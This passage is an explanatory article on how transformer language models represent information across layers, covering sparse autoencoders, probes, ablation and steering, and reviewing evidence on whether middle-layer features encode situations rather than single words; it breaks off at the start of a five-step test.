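# How middle layers of transformer language models represent situations beyond single words

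## What are tokens, layers and features?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The network turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in dozens of successive steps, called layers, to produce a prediction. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but not what the numbers in between represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Many report that the numbers in early layers mostly correspond to particular words, and that some in the middle layers correspond to something broader, such as a subject, a type of document or possibly a situation like a meal in a restaurant.

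Three sentences make the contrast between a word and a situation concrete:

- A: "The server took our order and cleared away the menus."
- B: "She asked for the soup, waited twenty minutes and left a tip."
- C: "The server rejected the sort order and the menu bar froze."

A and B describe the same kind of situation but share no content words. A and C share "server", "order" and "menu", but C is about software. A word detector inside the model should respond to both A and C, while something that represents the situation should respond to A and B but not to C. This is only a first test, because a detector for a list of dining words would also respond to both A and B.

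### From text to a prediction

A model reads text as tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually take one token and rarer strings take several; a single Arabic letter can take two. The training task, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens. With $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $c_i$ for everything that precedes it:

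$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid c_i)$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full path from tokens to probabilities. The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of $d$ numbers) for each vocabulary item. At this stage "order" has the same vector in A as in C.

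From here on, each token position keeps a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each adds its output to the stream:

$$h' = h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h')$$

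Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, $h'$ for the vectors after attention, and $h_\ell$ for the vectors the layer outputs. The formula omits a rescaling step before attention and before the MLP. Because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and all the attention and MLP outputs so far, and what one layer added remains unless a later layer cancels it.

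Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ from the residual stream. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions $j$ up to $i$:

$$a_{ij}=\operatorname*{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

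The number $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors, often 64 or 128. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream. In this way, a head could move information from "server" and "order" to "menus" in sentence A.

The MLP processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In the original design, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1h+b_1)$ are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. If attention has brought information from "took", "order" and "menus" to one position, an MLP neuron there can respond to the combination.

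After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the current position into one score per vocabulary item, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Given B up to "left a", a good model should put a high probability on "tip".

Real models repeat the layer many times. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Among the open models that researchers often study, Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026). "Early", "middle" and "late" have no fixed boundaries. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, uses layers 9, 17 and 22 as its early, middle and late layers. Layer 22 is about two thirds of the way through the model, which another author might well call the middle.

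### Why a position knows only what came before it

The sums in the attention formula run only over positions up to $i$. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, enforces this limit with a mask. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get zero weight. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

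Test sentences A and C both open with "The server". If nothing precedes them, the model has read the same tokens by the second word, so the residual stream at "server" is identical in both sentences at every layer. No feature at that position, however abstract, can distinguish the waiter from the computer. The sentences differ from the third word on, and by "order" the model can use "took our" in A and "rejected the sort" in C, though A might still be about an online shop until the menus appear. Later positions can represent the resolved meaning of "server", but later tokens don't change the vector at "server" itself.

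An activation therefore belongs to a single position, not to a whole sentence. Comparing sentences A, B and C requires either choosing which positions to compare or taking the highest activation in each sentence.

### Features as directions

A residual stream vector has thousands of entries, but the individual entries mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weight matrices, would not change the model's behaviour. MLP neurons are better candidates for meaningful units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many of them respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

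Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many entries. If $\phi$ is a vector of length one, the dot product $\phi\cdot h$ measures how far the state $h$ extends in the direction of $\phi$. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". Directions also suit the architecture, because a neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out a direction in a single step.

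The word "feature" can refer to several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions, the learned units of a sparse autoencoder (explained below) and the nodes of a circuit. In the broad sense, a feature is a direction or learned unit that responds to a describable property of the text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. The broad sense is the better starting point for situations, because experiments have to establish whether the model uses such features.

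Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong claim, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Many cases support the weak claim, but they don't guarantee that another feature, or the same feature in another model, will be a direction. A model may therefore not represent a restaurant meal as a single direction.

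Superposition is the leading explanation of why neurons respond to such mixtures. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions, if most features are absent most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, a feature of strength 1 also produces a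 reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the two others. A ReLU removes the negative readings but not the positive ones. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and mixed neurons can also arise without it.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a state is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock from many examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Bricken and colleagues give the standard form. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a list $f$ of $m$ feature activations, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$:

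$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)$$

The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them:

$$\hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows, one to detect each feature. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has $m$ columns, and column $i$, written $d_i$, is the direction of feature $i$. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training over a set $X$ of activation vectors minimises the loss

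$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher sets. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer features to reconstruct each vector, but the reconstruction is less accurate. Each column $d_i$ must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to match, without reducing the number of active features.

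Bricken and colleagues applied this to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Later work moved to the residual streams of full-sized models. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), for example, uses an SAE for Gemma 3 4B that maps 2,560 dimensions to 16,384 features. Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and its SAEs are trained to average between about 10 and 150 active features at a time, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). The penalty in the loss pushes activations too low even when a feature is clearly present, so most current SAEs replace it. Some keep only the $k$ largest activations, and others learn a threshold for each feature.

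The SAE's loss does not measure meaning or the model's predictions, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the model itself uses the SAE's features. Each input is also the residual stream at a single token (*At the Edge of Understanding*, 2026), so a standard SAE can find a situation only where attention has already gathered information about it into one position. Some researchers now train SAEs on longer spans.

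### How researchers read a feature

An SAE feature initially has a number but no name. To label it, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature is active, and read the passages with the highest activations. If these are all about restaurants, they label the feature "restaurants". Often another language model writes the label. Researchers then test whether the label helps predict the feature's activations on new text.

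A label that fits a feature's strongest examples may describe the weak ones poorly. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script across its full range of activations. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% where the feature was highly active and 25% where it was barely active.

The top examples also don't show where a feature fails to respond. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write new texts similar to a feature's examples and counted how often the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters found the missed texts nearly as close to the originals as real examples were. Only about 6% of the interpretable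 features failed in this way, but the sample leaned towards easy cases because the researchers excluded features that often stopped responding when the examples were cut to ten tokens on either side. That step would have excluded a feature that needs to process a whole scene before it responds.

### Probes, ablation and steering

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a linear probe instead. They label texts by hand or by rule, for example as restaurant scenes or other scenes, collect the activations $h$ at some layer, and fit a classifier that tests whether $w\cdot h+b$ is above zero. The vector $w$ is again a direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to compare the layers of a network, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews their later use on language.

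A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The information may still be present when a probe fails. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%. The first probes did poorly because the model represented the board in terms that the researchers had not yet tried.

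Ablation tests whether a model uses a feature by removing it and letting the rest of the model run. For SAE feature $i$, this means replacing $x$ with $x-f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. When Bricken and colleagues did this to the Arabic feature in a sample text, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. A matching experiment for a restaurant feature would remove it from sentence B and check whether "tip" becomes less likely. If nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because models often carry the same information along several routes.

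Steering instead adds a direction $v$, with strength set by $\alpha$: $\tilde{h}=h+\alpha v$. The direction can come from an SAE, a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. The best-known case is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz report that when researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." They take this as evidence that the model actively uses the feature, and that the feature is not a mere correlate. The result does show that the direction can drive the output, but ordinary text never puts the model in this state, so ablation is needed to test what the feature does at its usual strength.

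## What do features in the middle layers respond to?

Researchers have learned most of what they know about features at different depths by reading the passages that activate those features most strongly. Their reports since 2021 agree on a rough pattern. Features in the early layers usually respond to one word or phrase, often in only one of its senses. Many features in the middle layers respond to something that different words can express, such as a subject, a language, a sentence pattern or a type of document. Only a few of the reported examples come close to representing the kind of situation that test sentences A and B illustrate.

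### From word senses to sentence patterns

Two years before sparse autoencoders became the usual tool, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, split the activations of BERT into sums of a few directions. BERT is a 12-layer transformer from 2018. It learns by filling in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next token, so each position can use the words on both sides. The researchers wrote each activation vector $x$ as

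$$x=\Phi\alpha+\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha\ge 0$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the directions, called transformer factors. The list $\alpha$ holds the strength of each factor and is mostly zeros, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. This resembles the decoder of an SAE, except that an optimisation procedure works out $\alpha$ separately for each vector. A single dictionary was fitted to all the layers together, so the same factor can be followed from layer to layer.

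Factors that peak in the early layers mostly distinguish between senses of a single word. One of them responds to "left". The examples that activate it most strongly at layer 0 include "left his family", "left wing" and "left hand", but by layer 4 they are all forms of the verb "to leave". A classifier that used only this factor's activation at layer 4 identified the verb uses in a hand-labelled corpus with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech.

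Factors that peak after layer 6 follow longer patterns. For several of them, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest examples in each layer and counted how many fitted their description of the factor:

| What the factor responds to | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit conversion in brackets, as in "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
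| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| A list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Doing or making something again | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unit-conversion factor shows how such a pattern develops. At layers 4 and 6, it responds to brackets and numbers of any kind, including football scores and journal volumes. Conversions dominate only from layer 8 onward. Even then, the pattern is one of notation and has little to do with what is happening in the text.

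The factor described as "something unfortunate happened" is much closer to representing a situation. In one example a man died of heart ailments, and in another a drummer got frostbite in his toes. But both concern illness or injury, so a detector for words like "died" and "suffered" would also respond to them. The factor also fits its description almost perfectly by layer 4, which is early for a feature that has to combine information from a whole scene. Because the percentages cover only the strongest examples, they don't show how many accidents and deaths the factor missed.

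The researchers wrote their own sentences to test one factor that responds to strings of adjectives. Its activation was 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The activation changed little with other positive adjectives (9.2) or negative ones (8.2), but fell to 6.2 with neutral ones such as "natural" and "electronic". It was still 5.3 when a marker for an unknown word replaced most of the adjectives. The factor therefore seems to respond partly to the way critics write, as well as to strings of adjectives.

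A few factors combine evidence from words that are further apart. One responds to the opening of a biography. Yun and colleagues masked random words and fitted a linear model to the resulting changes in activation to find out which words this factor depends on. The person's name, date of birth, family relations and career all contributed. Another factor responds when a passage repeats itself, whatever the repeated words are.

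### Joining word pieces and splitting them up again

Researchers at Anthropic looked at individual MLP neurons instead. Since most neurons in ordinary transformers respond to a mixture of things, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, trained models with a different nonlinear function, SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The multiplication works entry by entry. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1, their outputs are roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, so larger inputs suppress smaller ones. An input of 4 to a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, but when four neurons each have an input of 1, each input shrinks to a quarter. This penalizes spreading a feature over many neurons. The models had between 1 and 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters.

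In the early layers, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons that join word pieces, such as one that responds to "ing" when it completes "Trend|ing". Other neurons respond to a whole token in only one kind of context. Three neurons respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to it in English. Others distinguish between uses of "<" in Python code, web markup and chat logs. The researchers call this process "de-tokenization" because the early layers turn the arbitrary units of the vocabulary into meaningful words and phrases.

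Late layers often split words back into tokens, a step the researchers call "re-tokenization". The model has to output one token at a time, so when it represents a multi-token word as a unit, it must split the word up again. For example, one neuron in the last layer is active on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "st|rag|glers". Another is active on "n" and promotes "app", for "n|app|ies".

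In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, combine words. They trained linear probes that could use only a small number of neurons, sometimes just one. For 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", they looked for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either of its words when paired with a different word. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases.

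The compound "social security" could still be identified from several neurons together. Three neurons in one layer all respond to it, but they differ in what else they respond to. When the researchers added up the three activations, the total for "social security" was almost completely separate from the totals for all other token combinations they observed. This is an example of superposition in a trained language model, and it means that a phrase can have a clear representation even when no single neuron responds only to that phrase.

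### What the strongest examples leave out

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand. For each of five model sizes, evaluators from the team judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary transformer of the same size, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and typically saw 20 snippets of text with its strongest activations highlighted. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

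In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model the figures were 42% and 33%. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a person can't recognise in one or two minutes of reading.

They later added a caveat to the paper that top examples show only whether a neuron responds to one thing when it is strongly active. They had hoped that top examples would also indicate how it behaves at weaker activations, but further experiments made them less optimistic. SoLU itself may make top examples a poorer guide to weaker activations. On its own, it made the models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. A rescaling step restored their performance, but it may also let weak activations carry other features unnoticed.

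Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the strongest activations of one neuron in the smallest Pythia model, and 16 of the top 20 were on the same piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also responds to "prime factors" and many other unrelated phrases, so anyone who read only the top examples would wrongly call it a German word-piece neuron.

The account of early, middle and late layers comes from a more informal exploration of the SoLU models, which the researchers describe as very preliminary. The blind comparison didn't test that account either. The individual neurons they report are best read as examples of what can exist at each depth, not as evidence of how common such neurons are.

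### Numbers of people, French text and Go code

One middle-layer neuron in the SoLU models responds to numbers, written as numerals or words, only when they count people. This requires context as well as the token itself, because the same "twelve" can count soldiers or euros. In English the counted noun usually follows the number, so the neuron's activation at "twelve" can depend only on earlier text that makes people the likely subject. Elhage and colleagues give "any clause that describes music" as an example of the kind of idea they found in the middle layers generally.

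In ordinary models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to still broader properties, mostly in the middle layers. These context neurons respond to most tokens in a certain kind of text, such as French, code in the programming language Go, or US Patent Office documents. To find them, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and tested whether the average predicted the passage's language or source. They then checked each token's activation to rule out neurons that respond only to, say, French nouns.

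Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model responds to it only in Go code. This suggests that context neurons help the model handle ambiguous tokens correctly. Ablation showed that the models use these neurons. Fixing one French neuron at zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the model's prediction error on French passages by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has over forty times as many neurons, removing one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

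Even these neurons don't match their names exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't activate in comments, the parts of a program written for human readers. Another group seemed to represent particular kinds of athlete, because they responded to the athletes' names. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, and that the supposed hockey neuron was apparently a neuron for Canada.

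Context neurons respond across different wordings, but being in French is a property of a document that a football report and a recipe can share. A neuron for a sport is closer to what happens in a text, although it would presumably respond to a match, a transfer rumour and a shop that sells boots.

### Abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet

By 2024, SAEs had made it possible to search for features without first deciding what to look for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. The smallest had about 1 million features and the largest about 34 million, though 65% of the largest SAE's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

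All three SAEs read the residual stream halfway through the model. The researchers chose this layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Their results describe only this layer, so they cannot show that it is more abstract than the layers before and after it.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from this work. Another feature responds to discussions of brain science, including books and courses about it. A third responds to transit infrastructure such as trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and even to wormholes. Some features respond to both concrete and abstract forms of an idea, such as code that contains a security vulnerability and prose about security vulnerabilities. A short list of English words could hardly identify both, since vulnerable code need not contain any of the words people use to discuss it.

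Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs only on text, but the features for the bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions also respond to relevant pictures, which detectors for particular text tokens would not do. This does not show that the features represent situations, because they could be responding to a shared subject. For example, a photograph of a train and a complaint about a delayed train are both about trains but do not describe the same event.

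To test these four features more systematically, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the feature's description in about 1,000 activations of each. The strongest activations all fitted well, and weaker ones fitted less well. For instance, the bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers had picked the four because they were easy to describe, so the ratings are weak evidence about the typical feature. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds whenever its subject comes up.

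### Trade, direction and bug reports in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample of features from several depths of one model. The paper studies a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku using a tool called a cross-layer transcoder. This tool resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the model's MLPs add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding the stream itself. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token.

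The researchers describe a pattern similar to the one in the SoLU models. Early layers commonly have features for specific tokens or closely related ones. One responds to "digital" and "digitize". Another responds to numbers ending in 6, as well as to "six" and "June", so even features tied to the input can be slightly abstract. In the late layers, many features promote a specific next token. One of these is active on several different tokens, each followed by the letters "dag".

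Features in the middle layers take more work to label. Ameisen and colleagues label them by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the other features they connect to. One such feature is active on the first letters of an unfinished acronym after an opening bracket. It is abstract, since it is active whatever the letters are, but it represents a writing task rather than a scene in the world.

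The paper also shows 50 randomly sampled features from assorted layers of each model, including the first, a middle and the final layer of Haiku. For each feature, it shows the passages that activate it most strongly, along with weaker examples spaced down towards zero. A commentator discussed some of these features in a blog post, *Layers of Meaning*. The descriptions below are that commentator's readings of six features, which were not chosen at random from the sample.

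In the first layer, one feature responds to the word "order" in connection with food and restaurants, as when someone orders chicken nuggets or eggs Benedict. It does not seem to respond to military orders or to books that are out of order. A second feature responds to comparisons and quantities, such as "many people" and "much faster". A third responds to "ima" as the end of "Hiroshima", which looks like detokenization. Like the SoLU neurons for "die", the "order" feature uses context only to identify one sense of one word.

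The three middle-layer features are broader. The first responds to passages about trade and commerce in English, French and Dutch, including a description of a town's ancient cloth trade and a phrase about the business of salt workers. The feature isn't tied to one token, since the passages are in several languages and don't all contain a word for "trade". Its exact subject is less certain, because the post also lists the word pieces "monast" and "relig" among those most associated with it, and these fit the history of old towns at least as well as commerce.

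The second feature responds to descriptions of spatial direction, such as "vertically", "laterally", "rearwardly" and the German "aufwärts" (upwards). *Layers of Meaning* interprets it as recognising a general situation of movement or arrangement in space. But nearly all the examples quoted are direction words, so a feature that responds only to such words in several languages would explain them equally well.

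The third feature is the best candidate for representing a situation. It responds to material that people send in when they report a technical fault: code with a traceback (the record a program prints when it crashes), the location of log files, screenshots of errors and an extract from a system log. These share little vocabulary, but they all serve as evidence of the problem being reported. The feature could still be a marker for the style of bug-tracking websites. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the feature on a fault reported in ordinary conversation, and on a log file that isn't part of a fault report. The post doesn't describe such a test.

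### Where the restaurant example comes from

Explanations of middle-layer features often use a family meal, a celebration or a restaurant visit as examples. These examples come from the blog post *Layers of Meaning*, which describes the first-layer feature for "order" and then says that features in the middle layers "might" respond to broader ideas such as these. The post offers them as illustrations, not findings, and does not connect them to any feature in Anthropic's sample.

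The feature that the post links to restaurants is a first-layer feature for "order". If the description is right, it should respond to "took our order" in sentence A but not to "sort order" in sentence C, a distinction that a plain word detector can't make. But it also shouldn't respond anywhere in sentence B, where a woman asks for soup and leaves a tip, because the word "order" never appears.

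## How can a situation feature be told from a word detector?

Several kinds of feature could respond to test sentence A, in which a server takes an order and clears away the menus. Sentences B and C, and a French translation of B, rule some of them out. The table shows where six imaginary features would be active if each did exactly what its description says:

| What the feature represents | A (a meal) | B (another meal) | C (software) | B in French |
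|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "menu" | yes | no | yes | no |
| The word "order" in its restaurant sense | yes | no | no | no |
| Any of "waiter", "menu", "tip" and "bill" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dining words in their dining sense, in any language | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The topic of restaurants | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The situation of being served a meal | yes | yes | no | yes |

These sentences alone cannot show whether a feature detects dining words in several languages, the topic of restaurants or the situation itself, because all three produce the same pattern. Researchers have developed tests that cover far more text. The simplest checks whether a feature depends on one word. A harder one checks whether a few words are enough to activate it, and the hardest checks whether it still responds when the wording changes completely.

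### Concentration on one word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million SAE features from six models. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the strongest activations and computed two numbers. The gap ratio compares the highest activation, $v_1$, with the second highest, $v_2$:

$$\text{gap ratio}=\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1}$$

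Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent word $w$ occupies. Variants such as "menu", "Menu" and "menus" count as the same word:

$$\text{purity}=\max_w \frac{\text{places occupied by } w}{20}$$

A feature counts as single-token if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token begins a new word.

Suppose one feature's two highest activations are 10 and 4, and "menu" and its variants fill 15 of the 20 places. Its gap ratio is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 and its purity is 15/20 = 0.75, so it is a single-token feature. A second feature's two highest activations are 10 and 9, and its most common word fills 4 places. Its gap ratio is 0.1 and its purity is 0.2, so it is not a single-token feature.

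The gap ratio is weak evidence on its own. In the random model that Cho and colleagues used for comparison, 1% of gap ratios exceed 0.77, so a value of 0.3 can easily arise by chance. The ratio can also miss word detectors, because a feature that responds equally strongly to "menu" and "Menu" has a gap ratio of zero. Requiring all three criteria is a much stricter test than using the gap ratio alone.

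In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, only 364 features met the criteria. Of these, 331 (91%) were in layer 0 and 17 in layer 1, and no other layer had more than 4. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48%, but they divide the total for all 12 layers by 24,576, the number of features in a single layer. The 364 features are about 0.12% of the model's 294,912. By the researchers' method, the prevalence is lower in Gemma-2-2B (0.47%) and Gemma-2-9B (0.14%). Without the rule about complete words, the count for GPT-2 Small would be 4,227 instead of 364.

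The sharp drop after GPT-2 Small's first layer may not be typical. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers list between 99 and 157 single-token features in each of layers 1 to 11. However, they found these with a second detector, which ignores activations and measures how closely each SAE direction points towards the embedding of one particular token. It accepts only features that rank in the top 1% of their layer by this measure. In a layer of 16,384 features, it can find at most about 164, and it may find dozens even where word detectors are rare. The similar counts across layers are therefore weak evidence about how the number of word detectors changes with depth.

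The results also depend on which SAEs the researchers use. With the first detector, single-token features were 46 times rarer in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size. The second detector found 328 of these features in layer 1 of the same Llama model. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-absence under the first detector to a conversion step that changed the Llama SAEs' activation values after training.

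### Removing single-token features

To test whether models use these features, Cho and colleagues ablated the ones that the second detector had found. They ran each model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and recorded how each ablation changed the model's final score for the feature's token. As a control, they also ablated other features of similar strength. They tested every layer in seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs, which gave 208 cases. In 178 of them, ablating single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than ablating the controls did.

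They also checked whether the layer still carried the token after the ablation. For this, they applied the unembedding matrix directly to the layer's own residual stream, a technique known as the logit lens, and ranked the vocabulary by the resulting scores. The last column shows how often the token stayed within twice its old rank:

| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Tokens that kept their rank |
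|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The researchers conclude that the Llama Scope features are locally redundant, meaning that other features in the same layer can compensate when one is removed. But the Llama and Gemma rows compare different models as well as different SAEs. The two Gemma-3-1B rows are better evidence because only the SAEs differ between them. The same kind of difference can appear for a single token. Both sets of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have a feature in layer 22 for "al", as in "et al." Removing that feature lowers the token's score by 0.38 with one set and by 2.72 with the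 other.

A statistically significant effect can also be tiny. The median drop was 0.0024 for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, compared with 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B, although nearly all the Llama tokens kept their rank within the layer. When a feature is active on the word "menu" itself, the test measures the score of a second "menu" immediately after the first, and real text rarely continues that way. The ablations show that these features carry the identity of a word, but they provide much less evidence about how the features help the model predict what comes next.

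Whether a feature is single-token is also a poor guide to what it represents. A feature for "order" in its restaurant sense would count as single-token, even though it distinguishes sentence A from sentence C. A feature that responds equally to "waiter", "menu", "tip" and "bill" would not count, because each word would fill about 5 of the 20 places, giving a purity of 0.25. Yet it would still detect only those four words, and "menu bar" in sentence C would activate it. Almost no SAE features are single-token, so the fact that a feature isn't single-token is very weak evidence that it represents a situation.

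### Inserting typical words into other text

A stronger test is to put a feature's typical words where they don't belong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with features that supposedly represent reasoning. These present the same problem as a restaurant feature, because worked solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "therefore", and a detector for those words would be active on most of them. The test has five steps:

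1. Run the model on 1,000 samples of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 samples of ordinary web text, all cut to 64 tokens. Record each feature's highest activation in each sample.
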